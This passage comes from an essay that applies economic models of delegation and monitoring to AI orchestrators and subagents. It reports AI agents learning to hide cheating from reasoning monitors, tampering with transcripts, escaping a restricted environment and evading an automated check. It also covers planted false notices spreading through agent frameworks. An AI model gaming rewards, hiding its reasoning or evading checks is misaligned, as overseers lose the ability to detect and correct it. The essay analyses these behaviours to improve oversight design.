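where d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions and K₁ and K₂ are the most each division can earn. The first squared term is the loss from a decision that doesn't suit local conditions. The second is the loss from decisions that don't match, and δ measures how much that matters. The firm can either leave each decision to its manager or give both to headquarters, which wants the highest total profit but knows only what the managers report.

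In a simplified example, each θ is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each manager cares only about his own division. The table gives the firm's average total loss.

| Who decides | δ = 1 | δ = 10 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Headquarters, knowing both conditions | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| Managers, each knowing both conditions | 0.222 | 0.249 |
| Managers, each knowing only his own | 0.375 | 0.496 |
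| Headquarters, knowing neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If everyone is fully informed, it makes little difference who decides. The more coordination matters, the smaller the difference, because a mismatch then hurts each manager's own division enough to make him compromise. Information matters far more, and it has to come from the managers' reports, so the question is whether managers report more truthfully to each other or to headquarters.

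Alonso and colleagues find that when coordination matters more, managers communicate better with each other but their reports to headquarters get worse. So leaving decisions to the managers can work better than centralising them, however much coordination matters, provided the managers care enough about each other's profits. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), an account for general readers, says this is contrary to what most people expect.

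Headquarters should make the decisions when managers are strongly biased towards their own divisions and coordination matters enough. Alonso and colleagues also find that managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other. Headquarters can therefore know more about local conditions than either manager does, although it observes nothing directly. Letting one division decide for both is best when that division has more private information than the other, bias is small and coordination matters enough.

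An orchestrator whose subagents can't message one another resembles headquarters. The subagents have no profits to protect, but each may still put its own subtask first because its prompt describes nothing else. If two subagents are editing the same program, one could choose the format of the data they share. The plan would show that they depend on each other but might not show which one knows more about the data.

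### Moving authority away from monitors

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports one of the best tests of these ideas in a working organisation, a field experiment with 600 government procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. These officers buy supplies for public offices, and monitors have to approve their purchases. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group was given some of the monitors' authority, another received financial incentives to buy well, a third received both, and a control group received neither.

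Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Financial incentives had little effect except where the monitor did not delay approvals. An officer who can't get a purchase approved in time has little opportunity to earn a bonus for a good price.

The monitors were there to protect public money, yet the government paid less once they had less power. This result depends on how the officers' faults compare with the monitors', so it doesn't show that monitoring is generally wasteful. A district with more dishonest officers or quicker monitors might have had a different outcome. An AI monitor has no obvious reason to delay an approval deliberately, but an overloaded one still delays the work, and the subagent may lose the opportunity that made the action worthwhile.

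### When a departure from the plan is justified

A monitor that compares actions with the plan will flag misconduct, honest mistakes and sensible responses to new facts. The share of each changes as the plan ages. Suppose 1% of subagents misbehave, and those that do depart from the plan in half of their subtasks. Honest subagents depart by mistake in 0.5% of subtasks, and also whenever new facts have made their part of the plan wrong. Each hour, this happens to 5% of the parts that are still valid. If nobody updates the plan, a flag soon becomes weak evidence of misconduct.

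| Age of the plan | Parts now wrong | Chance that a departure is misconduct |
| -: | -: | -: |
| New | 0% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 2.6% |
| 10 hours | 40% | 1.2% |

After ten hours, a subagent that departs from its instructions is barely more suspicious than one chosen at random. A monitor that blocks departures would then mostly force honest subagents to follow instructions that no longer make sense. It would also approve a subagent that kept following an outdated instruction.

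Whether to block a departure also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If allowing misconduct is ten times as bad as blocking a justified change, the monitor should block when the chance of misconduct is above 1/11, or about 9%. In this example, it should block departures from a new plan but not from one that is an hour old. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, are harmful enough to block even when misconduct is unlikely.

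Checking the goal instead of the steps avoids some of these false alarms. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes an interface that separates goals from tasks when a user supervises several agents. A goal is a condition the user wants to be true, such as having a confirmed ticket to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a way of achieving it, such as searching for flights and applying a coupon. OrchVis turns each goal into conditions that a program can check, and hides the tasks unless the user asks to see them. An agent that found a cheaper fare without using the coupon would therefore not trigger an alarm. An agent that paid with somebody else's card wouldn't trigger one either, unless a condition ruled that out. If a monitor checks only goals, the user has to anticipate every unacceptable way of reaching them.

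For the rest, the supervisor can ask the subagent why it departed from the plan. A dishonest subagent can invent an explanation, but somebody can check a specific claim such as "there is a gas pipe behind the plaster". It would be better if the subagent asked before acting, so that the orchestrator could update the plan. An unannounced departure would then be suspicious again. If honest subagents always asked first and the orchestrator approved every justified change, the figure in the table would go back to 50%, however long the run lasted.

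### Subagents that ask for changes

Most orchestrators can change an assignment only after a subagent finishes or an obvious error occurs. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is slow. Suppose a subagent runs for 40 steps and a problem is equally likely to appear at any of them. An orchestrator that must wait for the end of the run has a 12.5% chance of responding within five steps, because the problem would have to appear in the last five.

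POrchestra, a system presented in October 2026, lets a subagent pause at any point and send the orchestrator its current status, the change it is requesting and the tool results that support the request. The orchestrator can revise the subgoal, background information, tools or step limit, or stop the subagent. If the subagent continues, it keeps its full history.

In one example, a subagent had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland as it appeared on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. It could search the web and read current pages, but these gave only later figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, with instructions for retrieving the right version, and the subagent found the estimate of 56,081 at its next step. The solution used both the subagent's knowledge of what wasn't working and the orchestrator's knowledge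 of what other tools were available. However, the subagent made 26 attempts before it asked.

In another example, a subagent had arranged a booking when it received an email from someone its assignment didn't mention, and it asked whether the email mattered. The orchestrator told it to ignore the email if it was unrelated and to watch for a reply from the guest, because the user wanted a cab only if the guest confirmed within three minutes. The condition on the cab is the wider information that Hayek's man on the spot would have needed.

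Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and GAIA2, in which the environment changes while the agents work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the subagents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | GAIA | GAIA2 | GAIA2 adaptability tasks |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| AutoAgents, which fixes its team in advance | 67.9% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Single agent | 72.7% | 44.5% | 37.5% |
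| AOrchestra, which adapts between subagents | 75.2% | 43.0% | 24.1% |
| POrchestra | 77.6% | 55.5% | 46.9% |

POrchestra's lead was small on GAIA and much larger on GAIA2, as expected if its advantage comes from adapting to new facts. The fixed-team system solved none of the adaptability tasks, in which requirements change partway through. However, the percentages fit a set of only 32 such tasks, so 46.9% and 37.5% would be 15 and 12 tasks. The orchestrated systems also used a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, as the orchestrator, so their results aren't entirely comparable with the single agent's.

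In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues tested the requests more directly by taking tools away from subagents at random during a run. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. Alternatively, the orchestrator could check in every few steps. More frequent checks led to quicker recovery but cost more. On full GAIA2 tasks, frequent checks helped when requirements changed but could interrupt the work and lower overall success.

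Removing the supporting tool results from subagents' requests reduced success more than removing either the status or the proposed change. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator needing to judge whether a request is reliable. Preventing the orchestrator from revising the subgoal lowered the GAIA2 score by 10.2 percentage points, more than preventing it from changing the background information, tools or step limit. The requests made up about 9% of POrchestra's running cost on GAIA2, but its total cost was still about 40% below AOrchestra's, mainly because subagents wasted less work.

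Feng and colleagues also used the requests to train a small orchestrator. They first had a model check whether each request revealed a fault in the original assignment. If the user had changed the requirements partway through, for example, the assignment wasn't at fault. Training with the requests raised the orchestrator's GAIA2 score from 43.8% to 49.2%, while training with only the final results raised it to 46.1%. A supervisor reviewing departures from the plan could make the same distinction, since a plan that was wrong from the start needs a different fix from one that later events made outdated.

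None of these tests included subagents that misbehaved. A subagent trying to exceed its authority would also ask for more tools or a wider assignment, and an orchestrator trained to be helpful may grant too much. A subagent also won't ask about a problem it doesn't notice. Some subagents will look for a way around a problem instead of asking, as OpenAI's model did when it escaped from its restricted environment to post its results. Being able to ask would have given that model an alternative, though it might not have used it.

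### People who revise the plan during the run

If a change affects what the user wanted, a person may have to approve it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, an interface that shows the plan as a graph of subtasks and dependencies. Users can edit the graph directly or describe a change for a language model to make. They can also run one subtask at a time and inspect its result before continuing.

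Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory used AMBIPOM and a simpler version to repair faulty plans. Ten preferred to review the plan thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their repairs. Running a plan early uncovers facts that reviewing it can't, but it is unsuitable for irreversible actions. As the sessions went on, participants grew tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them. AMBIPOM's extra features reduced effort, but the plans were slightly better with the simpler version.

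He and colleagues then tested how well a language model revises a plan when shown all or only part of it. They damaged plans for solving math problems and told the model how to repair them. The table shows how often the repaired plan led to the right answer, excluding repairs that didn't fit back into the plan.

| Repair needed | Sees and rewrites one part | Sees the whole plan, rewrites one part | Sees and rewrites the whole plan |
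| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Change a subtask's description | 90.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Change the agent assigned | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge consecutive subtasks | 85.7% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 2.0% | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| Add a subtask | 12.8% | 37.8% | 86.0% |

Seeing the whole plan made little consistent difference to the first three repairs. It helped a great deal when the repair affected several dependencies, and being able to rewrite the whole plan helped even more. Rewriting the whole plan changed fewer than 3% of the subtasks that should have stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions named specific subtasks only when the model rewrote the whole plan. Still, a subagent that discovers a new fact is often the right one to propose a change, while the orchestrator is better placed to work out what else must change.

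It may not have to stop everything while it does so. When OrchVis finds a conflict, such as a flight that leaves before an evening show ends, it pauses only the affected branches of the plan and offers the user several repairs. Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users. Selective pausing also requires the plan's dependencies to be correct. If the plan omits the link between the flight and the airport transfer, the subagent booking the transfer will keep using the old departure time.

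## Does closer observation change how agents behave?

If the builder checks every socket with a spirit level, the electrician may spend his afternoon straightening faceplates and skip the cable test that nobody watches. The builder then knows more about the work but gets worse wiring. Blackwell's decision-maker never has this problem, because her observing the world doesn't change it. Holmström's principal avoids it by committing in advance to how she will use what she observes. Economists have described several ways that extra information can hurt a principal who can't make that commitment.

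### Learning why a task failed

In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) showed that when a principal can more easily get information about an agent's performance, the agent's incentives can weaken. In his framework, better information makes the principal's promise not to renegotiate less credible, so it is harder for her to commit to threats.

In an example with invented figures, half of all agents are able. An able agent succeeds 90% of the time if he works hard and 50% of the time if he doesn't. The others succeed 20% of the time whatever they do. Each agent knows which kind he is and wants to keep his job for a second and final period. The principal can dismiss him after the first period and hire a replacement, who has a 50% chance of being able.

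Suppose the supervisor sees only whether the agent succeeded. If able agents work hard, only 11% of those who fail are able, so she does better by replacing anyone who fails, and her threat to do so is credible. Shirking would raise an able agent's risk of dismissal from 10% to 50%, so he works hard if he values the job enough.

If she investigates and finds that he is able, she keeps him even when he fails, because a replacement would probably be worse. He knows this in advance, so he stops working hard.

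| What the principal learns | Success in first period | Able agents in second period | Success in second period | Successes over both periods |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Result only | 55% | 67.5% | 40% | 0.95 |
| Result and ability | 35% | 75% | 42.5% | 0.78 |

(Nobody works hard in the second period, because there is no later job to keep.)

The investigation helps her choose whom to keep, but she loses more from the drop in effort. With these figures, the information benefits her overall only if hard work raises an able agent's success rate a little, from 50% to less than about 59%, and it harms her if hard work raises the rate further.

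### Seeing the decision or seeing the result

In Crémer's model, the agent works less hard under closer observation. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes an agent who ignores useful information because acting on it would make him look incompetent.

Prat's numerical example could describe a fund manager deciding whether to buy a share that is equally likely to rise or fall. The manager is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody, including him, knows which. He receives a private hint about the share. A bad manager's hint is right half the time, while a good manager's hint is always right if the share will rise but right only half the time if it will fall. The manager cares only about how likely the investor thinks he is to be good.

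Suppose the investor sees both what the manager did and what happened to the share. If she expects him to follow his hints, she will form these beliefs about him:

| Manager's decision | Chance he is good if the share rose | Chance he is good if the share fell |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Bought | 67% | 50% |
| Stayed out | 0% | 50% |

Buying never looks worse than staying out and sometimes looks much better. A manager will therefore buy even when his hint favors staying out, so he is right only half the time. The investor can work this out, so he learns nothing about the manager's ability from the purchases.

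If the investor sees only whether the decision was right, she puts the chance that the manager is good at 60% after a right decision and 40% after a wrong one. The manager now does best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his hints and is right 62.5% of the time. The investor gets better decisions and learns something about him.

The harm in the first case comes from the two hints reflecting so differently on the manager. Let q be the chance that a good manager mistakes a falling share for a rising one. In the example, q is 1/2. With the other figures unchanged, Prat's condition for a manager to follow his hints in full view is

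(1 + 2q)/3 ≤ 1 − 2q,

or q ≤ 1/4. If good managers are at least that reliable about falling shares, the investor gains from seeing the decision, because the manager behaves the same way and she can judge him better. If they are less reliable, seeing it gives her worse decisions and leaves her with no better idea of his ability.

The informativeness principle doesn't apply because Prat assumes that the investor can't tie the manager's pay to long-term results. The investor also has to resist looking at what the manager did. Once a manager who follows his hints has decided, she always gains by looking, and she gains most when he would have ignored his hints if he had expected her to look.

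Only the fear of failure deters a manager from conforming, so the more reliably the investor observes results, the more she can safely observe decisions. Prat infers that it is best not to reveal a decision until its consequences are visible, and notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding.

Prat also cites evidence that US pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

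### A supervisor who overrules

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) consider an agent who has to find out which projects are worth doing. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If she learns, she picks the project she prefers, which is worth B to her. If only the agent learns, he proposes the one he prefers, which is worth b to him and αB to her on average. She accepts, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither learns, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

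B[E + (1 − E)eα].

The agent's investigation matters only when the principal is uninformed, since she otherwise overrules him. He therefore investigates until the expected gain from learning a little more equals its cost:

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where g(e) is his cost of investigating. The more often she is informed, the less he investigates.

Whether this leaves her worse off depends on α, which measures how well his preferred project suits her. For example, if b = B = 1 and g(e) = e²/2, then e = 1 − E.

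| Principal informed (E) | Agent informed (e) | Her payoff if α = 0.5 | Her payoff if α = 0.9 |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In this example, more information always helps her if α is 0.5, but a little information hurts her whenever α is above 0.5. If α is 0.9, she must be informed more than 89% of the time to do better than the 0.90 she would get by leaving everything to the agent. She has the most to lose from discouraging an agent who wants nearly the same things as she does.

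Overloading a principal therefore isn't always bad. She has to accept more projects she wouldn't have chosen, but her agents show more initiative because she rarely has time to overrule them.

An agent may also withhold useful information. If he tells the principal something that makes her investigation easier, she will be informed more often. On average, he receives a fraction β of b when she chooses and eb when she can't, so he has reason to tell her only if β is greater than e. An agent who knows his job well and expects little from her choices will therefore stay quiet.

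Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what the agent must not do, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes. In that case, more checking makes the agent behave better. The problem they describe arises when part of the agent's job is to find out what to do.

### Teachers with cameras

School attendance is a good example of the ordinary case, because everyone knows that teachers should be at school. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports an experiment in rural Rajasthan, India, where an organisation called Seva Mandir ran small schools with one teacher each. Seva Mandir had tried scolding teachers who were often absent and threatening to dismiss them, but 44% of teachers were still absent on a typical day.

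Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded a date and time the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted as attended if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 for each day they attended beyond the tenth. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. They could in principle lose their jobs for poor attendance, but Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study.

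Over 30 months, unannounced visitors found 21% of teachers absent in the schools with cameras and 42% in the others. Teachers who came to school were equally likely to be teaching in both groups, so those with cameras don't seem to have made up for better attendance by doing less. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras.

The cameras and the new pay rule were introduced together, so comparing schools doesn't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues separated them by using the way the bonus was calculated. Near the end of a month, a teacher who can no longer reach ten days earns nothing extra by turning up, but attendance counts towards a bonus again when the next month starts. They used changes in attendance around such points to estimate how strongly teachers responded to pay. They then estimated what attendance would have been without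 the bonus, and the result closely matched attendance in the comparison schools, so pay alone could account for the difference between the two groups.

The unannounced visits also suggest that being watched made little difference by itself, although an earlier version of the study was titled *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005). The comparison schools received one visit a month that didn't affect pay, and absence there stayed close to its original level. The cameras were still essential, because Seva Mandir couldn't have paid teachers for attendance without a record they couldn't falsify.

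### Workers behind a curtain

Closer observation lowered output at a mobile-phone factory in China. Three students worked on the assembly lines without telling the other workers they were doing research. Experienced workers taught them quicker ways to do the job, then warned them to follow the official procedure whenever a manager or customer came near. One student estimated that an unofficial way of applying barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the official one. Production slowed when managers watched, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty.

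The workers' reasons were consistent with Aghion and Tirole's argument. Explaining an improvement to managers took time, and managers wanted data that the workers didn't have. Some reports to managers were also too neat to be accurate. According to one student, a worker wrote down an hourly output of 240 without looking at the screen showing the count. Another worker said that managers would come over and complain if the figure differed from the target.

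The lead researcher then ran an experiment in which two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, worked behind a curtain for five months in 2009. The other 28 shifts carried on as before. The table gives the average number of defect-free devices per hour.

| Lines | Before the curtain | After the curtain |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Behind the curtain | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Others | 219.1 | 218.2 |

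Output behind the curtain rose by about 25 devices an hour, or 12%, relative to the other lines. The gain was as low as 7% in estimates that allow for differences between lines and between days. Workers are unlikely to have simply tried harder because they felt studied, because the night shift thought the curtain was there for the day shift, and its output rose more than the day shift's. The size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines were behind the curtain.

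In interviews, workers attributed about a third of the improvement to making small adjustments when something went wrong, a third to trying out ideas before having to explain them, and a third to no longer having to stop and put on a show. They could do this partly because the company's computers still recorded hourly output and quality, so managers could measure the results. The curtain hid actions but not consequences, which was the arrangement that worked best in Prat's example.

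A curtain can hide bad shortcuts as well as good ones. The workers believed their shortcuts did no harm, and the output figures included only devices that passed inspection. But a device could pass and still develop a fault after six months of use, which the figures wouldn't show.

### Civil servants in Nigeria

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared organisations in the Nigerian civil service using engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 public projects and a survey of management practices. Officials completed more of the work where they had more autonomy, and less where managers made more use of incentives and monitoring. An earlier working paper with the same title reports that incentives and monitoring were associated with 14% lower completion rates, and that officials never started 38% of the projects.

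The working paper suggests that officials have several tasks, that the incentives target the wrong ones, and that subjective evaluations give officials more room to respond unhelpfully. These officials resemble the salesperson who neglects the firm's reputation to earn a bonus for quantity.

This evidence is weaker than that from Rajasthan or the phone factory, because nobody assigned management practices at random. Governments may monitor organisations more closely when they are already failing, which would produce the same pattern. The study also groups monitoring with incentives, so we can't tell whether officials responded to being watched or to the incentives. Still, the finding agrees in direction with the randomised procurement experiment in Punjab, where officers with more autonomy paid lower prices.

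The field studies mostly fit Aghion and Tirole's distinction. Observation helped when the employer knew exactly what the teachers should do and could measure it reliably, but it did harm when managers enforced procedures that the workers knew how to improve.

### How AI agents respond to observation

Some of the economics applies only loosely to a subagent because it has no career. Crémer's mechanism applies least, since a subagent normally has no later job to lose. A version of it could still arise in training, where developers reward behaviour to make it more likely. If a grader reads a failed run and withholds the penalty because the search tool was down, the agent may learn to produce transcripts in which tools appear to be down.

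Aghion and Tirole's mechanism could also operate through training. Suppose an orchestrator repeats half of its subagents' searches and uses its own results instead. A subagent's careful search then affects the final result only half the time. If training also penalises long runs, it will favour less careful searching. This is a prediction from their model, and none of the experiments described so far tests it.

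Prat's mechanism seems to apply best, because an agent trained on a grader's score is in much the same position as the fund manager, who cares only about what the investor thinks of him. If the grader rewards steps that look competent, the agent has reason to take the step a competent agent would normally take, even when something it has just read suggests a different one.

AI agents can also change their behavior during a run, without further training, when they believe their actions will be observed. The agents that tampered with their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack did so because they wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would read them.

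A monitor's visible response to a violation can also help an agent avoid detection later. The OpenAI model that got past an automated check had already had an attempt blocked, which gave it some information about what the check was looking for. A monitor that records a violation without responding gives the agent less information, but it also lets the violation happen.

### Using information to detect or to reward

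A developer who finds misconduct in an agent's written reasoning can stop the run or fix the task that prompted it. The developer can also penalise the reasoning during training to make the agent less likely to write it again. The agent can then avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing.

An invented example shows when the second response earns the agent more reward. An agent earns 1 point for passing a coding test. It passes 30% of the time when it works honestly and every time when it cheats. A monitor that reads its reasoning flags 90% of the cheating when the agent writes down what it is doing and 20% when it doesn't. The monitor never flags honest work. The table gives the average reward for each approach.

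| Penalty for each flag | Honest work | Cheating openly | Cheating silently |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −2.60 | 0.20 |

Any penalty below 3.5 makes silent cheating the most rewarding approach. If the agent tries it often enough for training to reinforce it, the monitor ends up catching 20% of the cheating instead of 90%. The developer then sees far fewer flags and may conclude that the cheating has nearly stopped.

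A penalty above 3.5 gives honest work the highest expected reward, but only if the monitor stays this accurate. If it also flags 5% of honest runs, the penalty has to exceed about 4.7. If it flags no honest runs but the agent learns to hide its cheating so well that the monitor catches only 5% of it, the penalty has to exceed 14.

Researchers at OpenAI observed this in a real model (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They penalised the model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A small amount of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intention.

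Skaf and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a narrower penalty. When they penalised a model for using particular words in its reasoning, it learned to use other words and kept solving the task in the same way.

As of September 2026, OpenAI says it keeps a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, from the automated graders during reinforcement learning. Prat's investor needs to make a similar commitment. The developer gives up information when assigning rewards so that the reasoning stays honest enough to use for detection.

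The drawback of this commitment is that a grader that can't read the reasoning will reward some cheating it could otherwise have detected. In the invented example, the penalty would be zero, so training would favour cheating over honest work, and the monitor would catch 90% of the cheating as long as the agent kept writing openly. The arrangement is therefore useful only if somebody acts on what the monitor finds, for instance by repairing the test.

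Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough, either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when the grader sees only its output. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning too. If that reasoning tends to produce answers the grader scores highly, training reinforces both. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the training method, so the finding is a reason to extend OpenAI's practice rather than abandon it.

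Flags can also act like a training reward even when they are meant only for detection. A developer who discards every flagged run and trains on the rest still selects for runs that avoid flags. So does one who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, although choosing among ten finished models puts much less pressure on the reasoning than adjusting one model after millions of graded runs.

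Developers can still reward some of what they observe. The cameras in Rajasthan worked as a basis for pay because a teacher could hardly produce the right photographs without being at school. An agent's written reasoning is more like a teacher's own report of her attendance. An operating system log of the files an agent changed is closer to the photographs, as long as the agent can't edit the log. It is safer to base rewards on evidence like that than on the agent's account of its work.

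The same risk arises if developers train subagents to win an orchestrator's approval, because learning to write convincing summaries is easier than learning to do difficult work. During training, giving the orchestrator more to read helps only if the extra material is hard to fake.

A developer can test whether an agent has learned to behave or only to avoid detection by giving it tasks where cheating can be detected without reading anything the agent wrote. Guan and colleagues used impossible coding tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. If the share of runs flagged falls from 10% to 1% but the agent still passes the impossible tests as often as before, it has learned to hide its cheating.

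## What happens when the central monitor itself fails?

A monitor that no longer catches an agent's cheating has failed, even though its reports will look better than before. Central supervisors can fail for other reasons too. Suppose a building inspector approves a house with dangerous wiring. He may have misread the drawings, or the electrician may have given him a forged test certificate. They may both have trained at a college that didn't teach them about this fault. Or the inspector may have seen the fault and kept quiet because the builder pays him only once the house is finished.

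If the central monitor misreads the plan, rereading it would correct the mistake, but it wouldn't expose forged information. A second monitor with the same training would probably approve the same faulty work. If a monitor deliberately stays silent about a problem, showing it more of the plan wouldn't help, because it already has enough information to report the problem.

### An orchestrator that spoils good work

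In the earlier example of ten subtasks with a 5% error rate on each, an orchestrator that caught 80% of errors lowered the chance of a surviving error from 40% to 9.6%. That calculation assumed the orchestrator added no errors of its own. However, it may misread the user's request before it assigns anything, or put ten sound parts together wrongly. If it ruins the whole result in this way with probability h, whatever the subagents do, the task fails with probability

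1 − (1 − h)(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ,

where n is the number of subtasks, p is the error rate on each, and d is the fraction of errors the orchestrator catches and repairs. The benefit of the check is gone when this reaches the original 40%, which happens at

h = 1 − [(1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − d))]ⁿ = 1 − (0.95/0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 34%.

The table gives this break-even value for other cases. The last column uses the lower repair rate suggested by the results from command-line agents that checked their own work.

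| Subtasks (p = 5%) | Break-even h, 80% of errors repaired | Break-even h, 30% of errors repaired |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 3 | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 34% | 15% |
| 30 | 71% | 38% |

An orchestrator as error-prone as one of its subagents, with h at 5%, would still help considerably with ten subtasks, reducing the task's failure rate from 40% to 14%. With three subtasks and the lower repair rate, the same orchestrator would do slightly more harm than good.

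At a 14% failure rate, about a third of the failures come from the orchestrator. Perfect checking of the subagents would only lower the rate to 5%, because the remaining errors are the orchestrator's own. These errors may also be harder to notice. One subagent's mistake often conflicts with the other parts, but if the orchestrator misreads the request and ten subagents follow that misreading, their parts will agree.

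### Errors that start at the hub

An orchestrator's mistake can also reach every subagent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as an infection that spreads through the messages agents read. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In their model,

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βs_j(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ each round. An agent that doesn't may pick it up from any infected agent it reads, with probability β for each one.

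While few agents are infected, the equation is nearly linear, and the infection grows if

βρ(A) > δ.

Here A is the matrix recording who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. ρ(A) is 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers and 4 for five agents that all read one another.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counting which agents repeated it over five rounds. Each arrangement was tested in 20 trials. The spectral radius and growth factor in the table are calculated from their definitions.

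| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | Early growth per round, 1 − δ + βρ(A) | Agents infected at the end |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.3 | 100% |
| All read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.5 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.0 | 92% |

The codeword crossed a link to or from a hub nearly twice as readily as a link between two agents in the fully connected group. But that group has 20 one-way links and the hub arrangement has 8, so early growth is about the same in both. Neither arrangement did clearly better in fits to logs of real attacks, where the two hub frameworks had rates of 0.22 and 0.47 and the two fully connected ones had 0.27 and 0.36.

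The chain exposes a weakness in the spread condition. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached almost every agent in a single pass from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. A codeword also contains nothing to check, so an agent that repeats one has copied text rather than accepted a false claim.

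In their next experiment, they put a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source into one agent's standing instructions, and tried this in six widely used frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up infected, even though some of the teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, the infection rate reached 89%.

In two hub frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, the infection rate depended on where the notice started. It was 100% in both when the notice started with the supervisor, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker.

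The worker figures may make the supervisors look more effective than they were. Each team had four agents, so if the rate counts infected agents, a single infected worker would make it 25%, and in many runs even the worker with the notice can't have passed it on. LangGraph runs a worker only when the supervisor calls on it, so some of those workers may never have run. The difference between 10% and 100% is still too large to dismiss.

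One reason may be that subagents rarely question their instructions. In their proposal *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compare this to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large difference in rank can keep a junior pilot from speaking up. They expect AI agents to have a similar problem because training makes them follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. Each agent in a long chain may then pass on a mistaken request that no safety filter prohibits. The researchers want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person.

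### Testing messages before passing them on

The damage a hub does depends on whether it checks claims or only relays them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, centralized teams failed less often than independent agents, which seems to conflict with the hub results, but the orchestrators in that study cross-checked what they received.

Suppose one of ten subagents makes a false claim, and the others rely on whatever the orchestrator sends them. If the orchestrator copies the claim into everyone's next assignment, all ten rely on it. If the orchestrator catches 80% of false claims before passing them on, an average of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 subagents rely on the claim. If the subagents have no contact at all, only the one that made the claim relies on it, but nobody corrects that one either. If the orchestrator itself makes the false claim, all ten subagents receive it, no matter how well the orchestrator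 checks their work, because it has no reason to check what it already accepts as true.

Xie and colleagues tested a safeguard that intercepts and checks every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It releases claims that the record supports and sends back claims that contradict it to be rewritten. For the rest, the developer can choose to verify every claim, verify only those from influential agents, or forward them marked as unverified.

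The table gives average results for tasks with a planted false claim. A result is usable if it is complete and free of the false claim.

| Safeguard | Free of the false claim | Usable result | Tokens per usable result |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim checker, unknown claims forwarded with a mark | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
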